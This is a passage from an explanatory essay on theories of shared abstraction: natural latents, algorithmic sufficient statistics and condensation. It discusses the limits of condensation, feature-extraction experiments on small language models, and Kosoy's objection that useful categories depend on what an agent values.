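Requiring a one-to-one match between two observers' latents may be too strict, as a random walk shows. One observer could summarise the walk by its position at the midpoint, then at the quarter points, and so on. Another could choose slightly different cut points. Their latents would differ, but a few latents from one list would nearly determine each latent on the other. People who divide a continuous process at different moments could therefore still understand each other, though they would have to translate one concept into several.

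### Where condensation falls short

No perfect condensation of the XOR example exists. We could tag a for questions about a or c, and tag b for questions about b or c. We could then answer every question with the minimum number of bits except a question about c alone, which would take 2,000 bits instead of 1,000. Demski says such failures occur because "interaction information" can be negative. Here that means a and b are independent until someone learns c, which makes them completely dependent.

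The algorithmic version has trouble when the data is divided into small parts. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) considers single coin flips as givens. The probabilistic version finds the coin's bias as a latent, but the algorithmic version gains nothing from it, because recording one flip takes a whole bit even if the coin nearly always lands heads. Grouping the flips solves the problem but requires another choice about how to divide the data. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* reports a different remedy that Eisenstat may still be developing. The broadest latent would assign probabilities to the others, and a latent with probability p would then take log 1/p bits, which can be less than one.

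The probabilistic version has this problem too. Suppose the bias takes five bits, as in the coin example. Using it to answer a question about a single flip takes almost six bits in total, whereas recording the flip directly takes one. Using the bias saves bits only when people ask about many flips at once.

Demski also finds the tags somewhat artificial. A visitor could combine several questions into one, and the clerk could then fetch a compressed answer to just that question. Shared concepts would have no advantage unless storage were penalized too. The theory also ignores how long the clerk takes to work out an answer from the notebooks, so it treats an encrypted notebook as no worse than a readable one.

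The experiments in *Elementary condensation* used the score to compare ways of extracting features from the internal activity of small language models. On artificial data with seven planted shared features, a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, came 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did better than principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, on the openings of children's stories. But principal component analysis did better when the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first, because a few rarely active features can't describe a choice among 50 options well. The experiments did not test the theory's main claim, that two representations with good scores contain the same concepts.

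According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and prefers to explain what different agents have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world. Demski notes that the mathematics doesn't yet reflect this preference, because it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, up to relabeling. But these conditions apply only after the agents have settled on the same givens, which he suggests treating as questions that interest us.

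### Facts that matter more than others

Vanessa Kosoy objected to natural latents because useful categories also depend on what an agent values. The same objection applies to algorithmic sufficient statistics and to condensation, since all three theories measure errors in bits and weight every bit equally. A theorem may guarantee that two observers' abstractions agree to within ten bits, but one of those ten bits could record whether a drink contains nuts, which matters to a guest with an allergy.

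How best to summarize the ten noisy copies depends heavily on what the user of the summary values. A person who needs only the first bit of the key, because it tells her whether a machine is switched on, can use a one-bit summary. Another person cares equally about all 100 bits but can tolerate ten errors. By Shannon's rate-distortion theory, he needs about 53 bits, and his summary may still get her bit wrong 10% of the time. An engineer who wants to know which copying machine is failing would keep a record of the flips, which count as noise in the algorithmic account and do not appear in the natural latent.

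A defender of natural latents could reply that values only determine which existing latents people pay attention to. Distant chunks of a gas share a temperature whether or not anyone cares about it. I think this reply is right about temperature, but it only partly answers the objection. An agent's needs may lead it to group objects by a feature that makes up a tiny part of their descriptions, and the definition of a natural latent gives no reason to prefer that grouping to one based on most of what the objects share.

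According to Kosoy, a feature's importance depends on both the agent's preferences and the laws of its universe. Agents with different goals can therefore agree on which features matter. For example, people who build bridges and people who demolish them both need to know how much load steel can bear.

Condensation can naturally reflect an agent's values, because the agent can choose its questions according to what it cares about. Its matching theorem covers agents who ask the same questions, even at different frequencies, because a perfect condensation is optimal for every set of questions. If no perfect condensation exists, the frequencies also matter. In the XOR example, someone who rarely asks about c alone would store a and b, while someone who rarely asks about a alone would store b and c.
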